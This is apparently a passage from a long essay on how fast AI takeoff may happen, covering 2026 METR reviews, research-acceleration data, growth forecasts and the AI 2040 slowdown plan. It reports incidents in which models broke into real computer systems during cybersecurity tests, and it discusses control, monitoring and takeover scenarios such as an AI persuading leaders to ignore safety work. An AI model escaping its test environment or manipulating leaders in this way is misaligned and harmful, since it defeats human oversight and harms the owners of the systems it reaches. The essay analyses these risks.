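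Those limits are also getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model did too well for the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't reliably run a research project lasting several weeks by itself.

The October review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto its publication, though it removed nothing. Reviews of the related risk from AI that automates research followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low, but found the company's evidence for this inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Without other information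 about the model, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. In November it agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside reviewers' access has improved. The journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported that since October 15, six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep it from other developers.

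Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, thinks it is premature to discuss "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to verify. She wants companies and investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster progress could argue about how much risk to accept. Publication would also show which evaluators had been too friendly to the companies they assessed.

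Competition therefore limits how widely the lessons from weaker AI spread. A company may discover something its rivals will soon need to know, but keep it secret because it would also help them build stronger models. More years of gradual progress won't remove that incentive, though a law requiring disclosure might.

### How companies reacted to the incidents

A warning is useful only if somebody notices it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected. Anthropic found these incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a fourth while collecting transcripts to give to METR.

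The fourth incident happened in January, and the company took about seven months to identify it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. The response was thorough, but it depended on the company having kept the records and on an AI being honest and competent enough to judge other versions of itself.

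Companies and testers reacted within weeks of finding out. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their training to improve safety. AISI suspended its most dangerous cybersecurity tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran and rethink their design. It resumed most of its testing about eight weeks after reporting its incident (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These measures make it harder for an AI to reach the outside world, which is a different problem from making it less willing to do harm there. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the laboratories locked down their systems quickly, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's abilities.

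Companies also have reasons to play a warning down. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best explained by the faulty set-up and were not evidence that its models had bad goals. It later retreated from the letter, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's admission that the company could have handled the matter better. Critics point out that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops its promise to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risk is acceptable, whatever its rivals do. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and lists costly decisions the company has made for safety, such as delaying a Mythos model. Flexibility did let the company slow down after the incidents, but it also leaves the company free not to do so next time.

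### How governments and the public reacted

Washington began to take AI more seriously before any of these incidents became public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced a Mythos model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. Later in the year, US government directives led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). A government can therefore interrupt the use of an advanced model without a new law. But the change in attitude was incomplete, since in September Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

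Two regulators have started to use powers they already had. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic had warned the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models.

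The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

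Neither regulator's powers fit the problem very well. The Federal Trade Commission is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, but the people whose systems the AI agents broke into had not bought anything. The Next Web reported that some lawyers in Europe argue the AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover what a company does while it tests a model. If they are right, the European Commission could punish a company for an unsafe product but not for an accident in its laboratory, where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

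Congress could close such gaps, and the incidents did influence it. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which called for safety frameworks and independent checks on large developers. One supporter cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week, according to a statement from Trahan's office. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

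By December there were three main proposals, which the newsletter Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
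- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

None of the three bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic released a preview of Mythos in April 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, with two other versions in between. At that pace, it would release about eight more before the measures took effect. In the summer, FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observed that Congress had produced many AI bills but made little progress towards passing them. These three had still made little progress by early December.

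People inside the companies also raised concerns. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many did, the public would hear more about the danger, but fewer people worried about it would be present when the companies decided what to train next.

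All this supports the prediction that small accidents would frighten people before large ones happened. The evidence that fear produces binding rules is much weaker, because the institutions that acted fastest already had the legal power to do so. European legislators had written the AI Act before anyone knew about these incidents. Five months may be too short to judge Congress, but it would be a large part of the time available in a takeoff of a year or two.

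### How much this says about faster growth

The years since 2022 have been gradual, but growth has been too slow to count as a moderate growth phase. Even with heavy investment in AI, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios. At that rate, output would take about 16 years to double, compared with the four years in Christiano's test.

This matters less for researchers' laboratory results from these years. But those results all come from models that METR thought too limited to cause a catastrophe, so researchers can't tell from them whether the same methods would work on models without those limits.

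It matters much more for governments and the public. At 19% growth, almost everyone would see AI changing their work, and politicians would find it hard to ignore. A government might then act in weeks where Congress has taken months. It would also have far more to lose by acting. If restrictions on AI cut growth from 19% to 3% for a year, output would end that year about 13% lower than without them, a deeper loss than most recessions cause. When Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their training in 2026, it hurt hardly anyone outside the industry, and no government has yet had to ask voters to give up that much income for safety.

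## Whether a moderate growth phase will happen at all

People who argue over the value of a slower phase assume that there will be one. It will happen only if AI spreads far enough to raise the growth rate of the whole economy before anyone builds a superintelligence. AI companies release new models every few months, but a hospital or a steelworks may need years to reorganise around one, so superintelligence could come first.

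### Three pictures of takeoff

Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past two decades, the fields would then make each calendar year.

People who expect a fast takeoff think that once AI fully automates AI research, it would improve itself within months into something far beyond human ability. Physical technology would hardly change during those months, because the improvement would all be in software. The resulting AI would then need only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.

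In the "slow" picture, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but software isn't enough. AI has to automate physical work too, including making chips and the machines that make them. Physical progress speeds up more gradually, and its first signs appear before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all. They expect AI that automates science to make research modestly faster, or just to prevent a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. Some of them think AI will keep growth in the richest economies at 2% a year for a while longer, or raise it by half a percentage point.

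Only the "slow" picture includes a moderate growth phase. In the fast picture, superintelligence arrives in an economy much like today's, and in the sceptics' picture there's no explosion. Anyone who counts on a moderate phase to make AI safer is therefore assuming the "slow" picture is right, unless they expect governments or companies to create such a phase by agreement.

Cotra's yardstick also shows how much advantage a lead in AI would give. If technology advances ten years in each calendar year, a country six months ahead in AI has weapons five years more advanced than its rival's. At 400 years per calendar year, the same lead puts it 200 years ahead, and it could probably impose its will on everyone else. The yardstick is much less useful as a warning, because in the fast scenario physical technology is the last thing to change, so it would not speed up until superintelligence already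 existed.

### How little time there may be

Kokotajlo expects takeoff to be fast by Christiano's test because he expects superintelligence soon. He thinks world output would double within a year once superintelligence exists, so any four-year doubling would have to come from weaker systems. If superintelligence is only a few years away, those systems have hardly any time to spread through the economy and double its output.

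The arithmetic is demanding. Assume that world output grows at 3% a year up to the end of 2026, and that the one-year doubling begins as soon as superintelligence arrives. To fit a four-year doubling in beforehand, the economy would have to grow at these rates:

| Superintelligence arrives in January | Annual growth needed from January 2027 until then |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% |
| 2029 | 37% |
| 2030 | 25% |
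| 2031 | 19% |

Growth would have to jump to these rates within weeks of this forecast, and all four paths would still fail the eight-year clause of Christiano's test.

This need not conflict with Arnold's view that a gradual takeoff brings superintelligence sooner, because Arnold and Kokotajlo are answering different questions. Arnold compares two paths to an AI that is equally hard to build on either. Kokotajlo starts from an expected date and asks how much can happen before it. A forecaster who learns that superintelligence is closer than expected, but not that businesses are adopting AI any faster, should consider a sudden takeoff more likely.

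One objection is that even a superintelligence would need time to build factories and power stations before output could double in a year. That delay would allow more time for a four-year doubling to happen first, but it wouldn't help with safety, because people would need the moderate growth phase before superintelligence to learn from weaker AI. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, for example, output could double between 2029 and 2033 and then double again in a single year. This would meet Christiano's four-year condition without a moderate growth phase before superintelligence.

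Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that world output will grow by 25% a year before AI is far beyond human ability. His doubt applies if timelines are short, if AI can drive an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, and if companies don't deliberately slow down. He isn't very confident, but he thinks takeoff may be too short for such growth and there may be too few chips to run AI across the economy.

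The supply of chips could limit how much work AI adds to the economy, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If companies had ten million advanced chips, and each could run one AI worker around the clock, those AIs would put in as many hours as about 42 million people working 40 hours a week. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so this would add little more than 1% to the workforce, and the companies would want many of the chips for their own research. The limit would be looser if AI workers were much better than human ones, or if the same chips could run many more of them. Even so, it would take far fewer AI workers to transform a laboratory's own research than to transform the world economy.

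Greenblatt also warns that smooth progress doesn't guarantee a long takeoff. In his example, developers reach superintelligence just by using more computing power. Training the first AI that transforms the economy takes 3 × 10^33 operations, and training superintelligence takes 10^34. Progress is smooth throughout, but superintelligence needs only about three times as much computing power as the earlier AI, so developers might reach it within a year.

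### The case against watching output

Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by output, even if timelines are long. He cares most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. That point could come years before a visible takeover, and either before or after growth speeds up. The point of no return and faster growth both depend on what AI can do, but they may depend on different abilities, and each follows those abilities after its own delay.

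The point of no return might come before a moderate growth phase, partly because of cost. AI has to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs to speed up the whole economy, but a single system that could become the power behind a political faction could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Growth is also slowed by the need to build factories for new products and by established companies resisting competition, whereas a seizure of power can be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

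Kokotajlo observes that few people were working to prevent an AI takeover, so a hostile AI might not need to seize anything if it could persuade leaders to keep ignoring them. People could also do the damage themselves by using AI for propaganda until nobody can agree on what the danger is. Or rival governments could keep their best AI secret, and then the economy would hardly benefit from it while the danger grew.

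As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European powers had conquered much of the world by 1700, before the Industrial Revolution and the takeoff in world output. One critic replied that growth was already unusually fast by then, at least in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14% in the five centuries before. World population growth doubled between the same two periods, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year.

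Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, though he considers the share prices of AI companies better still. By that measure, investors already expect a great deal. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026.

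The historical record that AI Impacts compiled is a reason to expect smooth growth in output, because world output has almost never doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. But the record doesn't refute Kokotajlo's argument, because it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive before or after that growth. Growth has usually built up gradually because inventions take time to spread. If AI also spreads slowly while laboratories improve it quickly, superintelligence is more likely to arrive before the economy has changed much.

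Output is still a fairly good measure of how visible AI has become to governments and the public, but a poor measure of how dangerous the most capable AI is.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best evidence about what happens inside an AI laboratory is METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

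METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

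METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The part caused by AI matters more than the total acceleration for whether an intelligence explosion is likely, because faster research produces better AI, which can speed up research again. Extra chips also speed up research, but someone has to buy each one. The guess is uncertain, and METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration.

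In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 18, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A doubling in the share of tasks that AI can do needn't double the speed of research, because people still have to do the rest. If AI does a share *a* of the work in no time at all, and people do the remainder at their old pace, then

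*speed of research = 1 ÷ (1 − a)*

with a value of 1 for people working alone.

| Share of research work done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 |
| 46% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The first two rows use OpenAI's percentages as an illustration. Its researchers hand only part of their work to agents, and experiments still take time to run however quickly AI writes the code.

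The table helps explain why sceptics and believers can look at the same laboratory and draw opposite conclusions. For a long time, the work that AI can't do keeps research fairly close to its old pace. But each further piece of work that AI takes over speeds research up more than the last, so the gain between 90% and 91% is as large as the gain between zero and 53%. A bottleneck that delays takeoff can therefore also make it more sudden once the bottleneck is gone, which would make several years of moderate growth less likely.

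AI is also managing longer tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach around seven working weeks by November 2027.

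The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the times humans took on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But because the trend is so steep, that error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time might still be wrong if METR's fastest testers worked on the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

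All of these tasks have answers that someone can check. Models did much worse when METR gave them work that requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the new evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve AI largely by rewarding correct answers, which is hard to do if nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was good. Patel's August 2026 interview with Greenblatt opened with whether AI research is checkable enough for AI to improve itself in this way.

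If judgment takes up 10% of research time and AI can't help with it at all, research can't go more than ten times as fast as before, even if AI does the other 90% instantly. At that speed, a laboratory could still make twenty years of progress in two, and the economy might have barely changed by then.

### How little the economy has changed

The economy doesn't show a comparable acceleration. Axios attributed the latest upward revision of third-quarter US growth, to 4.3%, partly to investment in building AI. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside turns out to be useful. A rise in productivity would be a better sign that AI is doing people's work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, and at that rate output per hour would take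 33 years to double.

AI research may be going twice as fast at one of the leading laboratories while American workers' productivity rises at a fairly normal pace. We would expect this at this stage if either the fast picture or the sceptics' picture is right. It fits the "slow" picture less well, because on that picture physical progress should start to speed up before AI can do all of science. The gap could still close, since companies may be learning to use AI in ways that take a year or two to appear in the statistics.

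In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and believe the explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They expect something like 4% or 5% in advanced economies, which would double output in 14 to 18 years.

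Moll and Imas contrast this with forecasts from people in the AI industry. Amodei has suggested that AI could raise growth to 10% or 15% a year, which would double output in five to seven years. That would be a good example of a moderate growth phase. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year. But Anthropic's economic model shows double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

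Moll and Imas's forecast is much less reassuring when combined with their view of AI's capabilities than it is alone. Many readers will be reassured that it rules out an economic upheaval for at least a decade. But if AI's capabilities keep growing explosively while economic growth stays at 4% or 5%, superintelligence could arrive in an economy that has hardly changed.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. They expect human limits to persist in research as well as in business. METR's results on judgment didn't surprise Kapoor, who told reporters that researchers need to do much more work to understand them.

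If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will spread before anything like a superintelligence exists, and people will have time to adapt. But growth would probably stay too low for a moderate phase, and there would be no explosion for such a phase to soften. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, where mistakes can do serious damage and rules change slowly. It's weaker for AI laboratories, which can adopt a new tool the day they build it and have strong reasons to.

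### Forecasts after METR's study

METR's study of Anthropic changed several forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Attributing 80% of the acceleration METR measured to AI gives roughly the same figure. This speedup puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

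Much of the new forecast concerns the *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated when it would arrive by several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
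| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it allows for AI speeding up its own development, which the simpler methods mostly leave out. It gives a later date if the runs must also match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May. The methods give fairly similar dates, but they aren't independent. Several use the same few months of data from Anthropic, so if its recent progress turned out to be a temporary burst, those methods' dates would all be too early.

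All the forecasters in the group now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. ronbodkin's version of the group's model, in which one kind of research judgment improves more slowly, gives February 2029 instead. That difference is important for anyone working on alignment, but it barely changes the prospects for a moderate growth phase. Even if superintelligence didn't arrive until 2029, such a phase would require the economy to grow at more than 30% a year from now on.

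Others think the group has moved too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027, and argues that METR's study is evidence only about the automation of AI research. The group's model assumes that more AI research is enough to get from there to AI that beats top experts in every field. People with longer timelines dispute that assumption because they think AI will also need data from other fields, and METR's study isn't evidence about that.

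Tadepalli's argument also gives the most plausible way for a moderate phase to happen. If AI can learn medicine, law and engineering well only by working in hospitals, in courts and on building sites, companies will have to spread it through the economy before they can build a superintelligence, so growth would come first. If AI can learn these things from simulations, or from a few thousand paid experts, companies could build a superintelligence without spreading AI through the economy first.

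In a November debate hosted by Patel, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed less than Patel had expected. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil expects robots to do simple household jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed next year. His median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves plenty of time for a moderate phase, but a 20% chance of missing that phase altogether is still substantial.

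Davidson's 2023 estimate of a three-year takeoff was slower than these forecasts, but even that left little time for weaker AI to raise growth. A newer toy model of his, which Lifland and colleagues include among their methods, gives superintelligence in around a year if AI can sustain an explosion through software alone. The two estimates start from different points, so they don't mean that takeoff has become three times as fast. But the newer one leaves out the physical automation that would have made the earlier takeoff visible to everyone.

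### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano, who did more than anyone to popularise "slow takeoff", now gives serious weight to a path with no moderate phase. He gave three public lectures in Toronto in November, shortly after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person against the US military. He also told the audience to expect AI itself to speed up AI progress, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026).

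A week later, on Patel's podcast, Christiano put the risk of a takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He was speaking for himself, not for the board. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that METR's finding and a month of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had influenced him.

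These forecasts are about dates and dangers, not growth rates, so they don't directly update his 2018 test. But his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is also roughly a one-in-three chance that no moderate phase comes before it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Christiano sees very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth". Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the dates. The dates make a large difference here, because Christiano used to expect weaker AI to have years to transform the economy.

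Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, mainly because of the risk of theft. He told Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed its use for safety, someone would probably steal the system or the methods behind it. Whoever was least willing to slow down could then take the lead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated" intruders had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work.

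He estimated that fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Businesses could deploy existing models during those months, which would bring the economy a little closer to a moderate growth phase. But a year isn't long enough to complete one. Even if growth rose to 19% on the first day of a year-long pause, output wouldn't double until three years after the pause ended.

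## A plan for a decade of capped growth: AI 2040

Governments could try to create a moderate growth phase by restraining AI for much longer than a year. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt, who co-wrote it, had doubts about fast growth before superintelligence, but they applied only if nobody slowed down on purpose, so they don't apply to this scenario.

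### From an agreement to superintelligence

In the late 2020s, the scenario's US president concludes that AI companies are close to an intelligence explosion nobody can control, and offers China a joint slowdown. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They find existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. They then put nearly all the chips in data centres that the other country's inspectors can audit.

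*AI 2040* estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Some of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take a year or two to develop. The equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Each country would still regulate its own companies, so the plan doesn't need a world regulator.

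Companies would also have to publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including their training methods and alignment techniques, but customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then look for dangerous practices and hidden biases, and companies that had fallen behind could catch up. Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence to keep it from rivals, which it would have had no reason to do under this rule. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, but he doesn't trust the auditors.

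Next, the two governments set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Companies in both countries can train and sell anything below the limit. In the early 2030s, they approach top-expert-dominating AI over a few years instead of racing to it in one. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit at a level Kokotajlo thinks is weak enough for people to control but strong enough to transform the economy.

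The AIs then work on alignment, while people confine them to secure data centres and monitor them. At first people use them mainly to make AI honest enough to trust with more important research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years.

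Even if each tenfold increase in staff only doubled the speed of research, a billion AIs would work 64 times as fast as a thousand people, and 6,400 times as fast if each also thought 100 times as quickly. Experiments would slow them down, because a training run can take months no matter how fast its designers think. But if most of the speedup remained, a pause of a few years at this level would be worth far more than the same pause today, provided the AIs weren't deceiving anyone.

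If alignment isn't solved by 2040, the pause can continue. In the scenario, it is solved, and governments give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people still make everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says this last step happens quickly for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs asked for more time, until 2100, to be sure, people should agree.

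The plan also provides for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses, partly to answer Davidson's objection that accumulated computing power would make a renewed race faster.

### Why a slowdown brings 85% growth

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. AIs and robots don't have to be cleverer than people to produce this growth, because they can do the same work more cheaply and their number can double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can produce chips and robots.

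Suppose they start by doing 1% as much work as people do, their number doubles twice a year, and output is proportional to all the work done.

| Year | Work by AIs and robots (people = 100) | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 3% |
| 2 | 16 | 116 | 12% |
| 3 | 64 | 164 | 41% |
| 4 | 256 | 356 | 117% |

In this example, there is only about one year of moderate growth between ordinary and explosive growth. Real growth would be slower, because land, energy and raw materials can't multiply as fast as robots. But if the example is roughly right, a moderate growth phase would be very short even with AI capabilities frozen, unless governments also limited the number of AIs and robots.

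In the scenario, governments hold growth to about one doubling a year by selling a limited number of permits for computing power and robots, though Kokotajlo doesn't count this among the plan's core principles. They fear that faster growth would destabilise their societies and restart the arms race. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown nine times as much as China's, and America could easily crush its rival.

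Five years of growth at the limit would multiply output by 32, compared with 1.16 at 3% a year. In AI 2040's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

In this scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, compared with about 60% now. The permits pay for a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The plan ties the dividend to computing power rather than total output, so it can rise 64-fold in two years while output at most quadruples. Kokotajlo expects people to be rich but bewildered. To avoid gradual disempowerment, they would have to secure a legal right to the dividend before employers stopped needing them, and they would have only a few years to do it.

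A sympathetic reader of the plan guessed that growth under it would be between 30% and 60% a year. Most economists expect much slower growth. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their median forecast was 3.5% a year even if AI progresses rapidly. The extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32% higher by 2030.

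In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the growth figures overly optimistic but thinks the plan would still make sense with much lower ones. Its safety benefits would remain, because they come from limiting what AI can do. But lower growth would leave less money for the dividend, which is a large part of what would keep voters supporting the agreement.

### Whether this would be a "slow takeoff"

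The published figures don't give growth for every year, but on one path that fits them, world output grows 3% a year until the end of 2029, 15% in 2030, 38% in 2031, and 83% a year from 2032 to 2039. On this path, output grows 200-fold over the 2030s.

This path meets the four-year condition in Christiano's test. Output almost triples in the four years to the end of 2032, and it doesn't double within any single year before 2040, because at 83% a year a doubling takes nearly 14 months. But the path fails the eight-year condition, because output rises by only 41% in the eight years to the end of 2030 and then more than doubles in the next two, rising by 153%. So the slowdown would count as a "slow takeoff" by the four-year condition, which is the one people usually quote, but not by Christiano's full test.

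AI 2040 meets even the four-year condition only because it limits growth. In the example without a limit, output rises by less than two-thirds over the first three years, then more than doubles in the fourth. Governments could make almost any takeoff "slow" by this condition if they held growth at 99% a year for long enough, though people living through it would not call it slow.

Growth of 83% is also nearly three times the usual threshold for explosive growth, so most of the 2030s in this scenario wouldn't be a moderate growth phase. The plan keeps each AI's capability moderate but lets the economy grow explosively. That is a sensible choice if the danger comes mainly from AI that outthinks people, but a worse one if it comes from societies changing faster than their institutions can adapt.

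### Why the authors set a pace

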